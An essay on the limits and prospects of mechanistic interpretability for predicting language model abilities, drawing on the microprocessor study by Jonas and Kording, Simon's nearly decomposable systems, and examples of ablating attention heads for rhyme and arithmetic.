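Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording ran the openings of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation.

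Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether three video games still started. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games started. The remaining 385 transistors each affected one or two games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong performs some small operation, such as part of an addition, that happens to matter for starting that game. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would probably not help predict what happens in a fourth game.

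Observing the transistors was misleading too. A few transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they show were not directly related to brightness. None of the methods led to the account that engineering students learn. In that account, transistors form gates, gates form adders and registers, and the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction and carries it out.

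In language models, Bair and colleagues' "universal heads", whose removal disables both maths and coding, resemble the 1,560 transistors that every game needed. But Jonas and Kording tested particular methods, and interpretability researchers have others, such as patching values between prompts that differ in one respect. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Engineers do understand the processor from its parts, so the study does not show that this is impossible. It helps them that people designed the chip in modules and named each one, which nobody did for the inside of a trained model.

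### How short an explanation can be

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the search for mechanistic explanations deserves much less money and attention. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and they think researchers should likewise study AI models from the top down.

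They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to work with probably can't capture a large model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If that were enough, they reason, people could probably make the model far smaller.

This argument is persuasive for an explanation of everything a model does, but a forecast answers a much narrower question. For example, the forecast "Qwen3 14B finds a full rhyme about 60% of the time" is short, but nobody could use it to write a couplet. A forecast can therefore be short even if the model is no larger than it needs to be.

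A complicated object can also have a short description. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) completely describes a square of 64 letters in 35 symbols by naming the few small blocks that recur in it. This works only because the blocks repeat. If no part of a structure can be inferred from any other, its shortest description is the structure itself. How far researchers can summarise a model therefore depends on how much its weights have in common, which they can investigate. An encouraging case is the successor head in Pythia, which uses the same representation of order for numbers, days and letters.

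Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. This objection is harder to answer, because a description that is right about 95% of prompts might be enough to forecast a benchmark score but could miss the one prompt that leads to serious harm.

They support their case with the field's record up to May 2025. For example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Later studies that tested circuits with different wordings found similar problems. This record is good evidence of what was practical, but it can't establish what is possible, especially while researchers still disagree about how easily neurons can be interpreted.

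They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaningful patterns across many neurons and use them to change a model's behaviour. This still requires examining the inside of the model, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the units to study.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon worked out when it is safe to use larger units. He imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but inside each room only thin partitions separate the cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to even out. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because parts in the same group affect each other strongly and the groups affect each other only weakly.

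The temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

Σ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ), with the sum running over every other cubicle j

where rᵢⱼ is large if heat passes easily between the two cubicles. Suppose that there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Let r be 100 between cubicles in the same room and 1 between the two cubicles that share the wall between the rooms. Temperature differences inside a room then fade about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms. If one room starts with cubicles at 30° and 10° and the other with both at 10°, the first room soon settles at about 20°, and both rooms then slowly approach 15°. One thermometer per room is enough to predict the slow stage.

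If transformers were nearly decomposable, researchers could summarise each group of components by its overall output and ignore its internal details. There is some evidence that they are. The heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, for instance, contributed little to answering questions. But circuits for different tasks often share most of their components, and every component writes to the same residual stream.

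Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property, but thought many natural ones do. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers. One builds a watch of 1,000 parts in a single run and has to start again whenever the telephone rings. The other makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption undoes very little work. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution may favour modules for a similar reason, but it isn't clear that this applies to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and keeps its progress from one step to the next.

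*The architecture of complexity*, a later commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, objects that complex systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy. Simon hoped that these matter less than the connections that follow it. In a language model, they may matter a lot if the parts are grouped into heads or layers, and less if researchers find better groups. The pieces of weight matrices that Braun and colleagues found may be a better starting point, since their model needed few of them at each token.

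### Regularities in the world

Another reason for optimism is that training doesn't produce arbitrary programs. Language models learn from text about a world in which Tuesday follows Monday and words that rhyme share sounds. Capturing such patterns improves a model's predictions, so one might expect to find them inside it. Cryptographers, by contrast, design hash functions, which turn a text into a scrambled code, so that nobody can find a shortcut for predicting the output. A random starting pattern in the Game of Life is a poor comparison because no training shaped it. Even in the Game of Life, the Hashlife algorithm can run many patterns far faster than step-by-step simulation by storing results for blocks that recur.

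Successor heads fit this argument well, but models can capture the same regularity in different ways. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B both rhyme, but only Gemma relies on moving information about the rhyme to the line break. If most large models learn to rhyme because so much of their training text rhymes, a forecaster might predict the ability better by studying the text than by studying the heads. The argument from regularities would then support forecasting in general, but not forecasting from the parts.

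The argument also concerns what researchers should find, and does not show that they have found it. Stephen Wolfram writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that there is still no "scientific big picture" of what happens inside neural networks.

### What the word "sonnet" refers to

Predicting a model's abilities would take more than a complete theory of the model. The weights and the prompt determine how likely the model is to write each text, but predicting whether it can write a sonnet also requires a definition of which texts count as sonnets.

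If a language model writes a sonnet that rhymes "love" with "prove", a judge who follows the practice of English poets would accept it, but one who follows a dictionary of present-day pronunciation would reject it. The model is the same in both cases, so studying its weights further can't settle whether it has written a sonnet. That depends on the sounds of English and on literary convention.

The microprocessor study has a similar gap. A complete wiring diagram of the chip contains nothing about Donkey Kong, because the game's program is stored elsewhere. Jonas and Kording draw on David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Most research on heads and layers is about the procedure and the parts. Predicting an ability also requires a theory of the problem, in terms that connect with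 what the components represent. For rhyme, the theory could be a list of word endings that count as matching, which a researcher could compare with the model's features for sounds.

Some tasks have a much simpler theory than others. The rules of addition fit on a page, but there are no such rules for writing a sonnet's turn, the point where its argument or mood shifts. Researchers should therefore be able to predict how well a model adds from its attention heads and layers long before they can predict how well the same model writes poems.

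### Two bad inferences

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should examine the concepts and assumptions behind their explanations. Some of the reasoning that connects a model's parts to its abilities needs this scrutiny.

It is wrong, for example, to infer that something made of simple operations can do only simple things. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Five of these gates are enough to add two binary digits, a and b:

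c = NAND(a, b)

last digit of the sum = NAND(NAND(a, c), NAND(b, c))

carried digit = NAND(c, c)

For 1 + 1, c is 0, the last digit is 0 and the carried digit is 1, which gives 10, the binary form of 2. None of the five gates can add on its own, but together they can. Larger arrangements can add longer numbers, and the processor in Jonas and Kording's study ran three video games with only one type of transistor. So even though attention heads only compare, weight and copy vectors, that doesn't settle whether a model can write a good poem. Simple parts can compute anything in some arrangement, but a trained model has one particular arrangement and a fixed number of layers.

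We also can't infer that a head contains arithmetic just because removing it destroys arithmetic. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. All the ones that can't display video have damaged video cards, so the card is evidently necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. Bair and colleagues likewise describe their maths heads as necessary but not sufficient.

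Suppose one head copies the first number in "27 + 15 =" to the end of the prompt, where an MLP does the addition. Without the head, the MLP has only the 15, and the model gets its sums wrong. But the head does no arithmetic itself, and it also copies the 27 for "27 − 15 =", so removing it ruins subtraction too. The head L16H21 in Llama 3.1 8B, which tends to attend to the first number, may have a similar role.

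To show that a head does the addition itself, a researcher would need evidence that its output depends on the total. For example, the head's output should be similar for "27 + 15 =" and "30 + 12 =", and inserting that output into a prompt with a different total should change the model's answer to 42. Jonas and Kording mention a stricter standard, which is to describe a part so accurately that an artificial replacement could do its job. The head in the invented example could meet that standard, but its replacement would copy a number rather than add.
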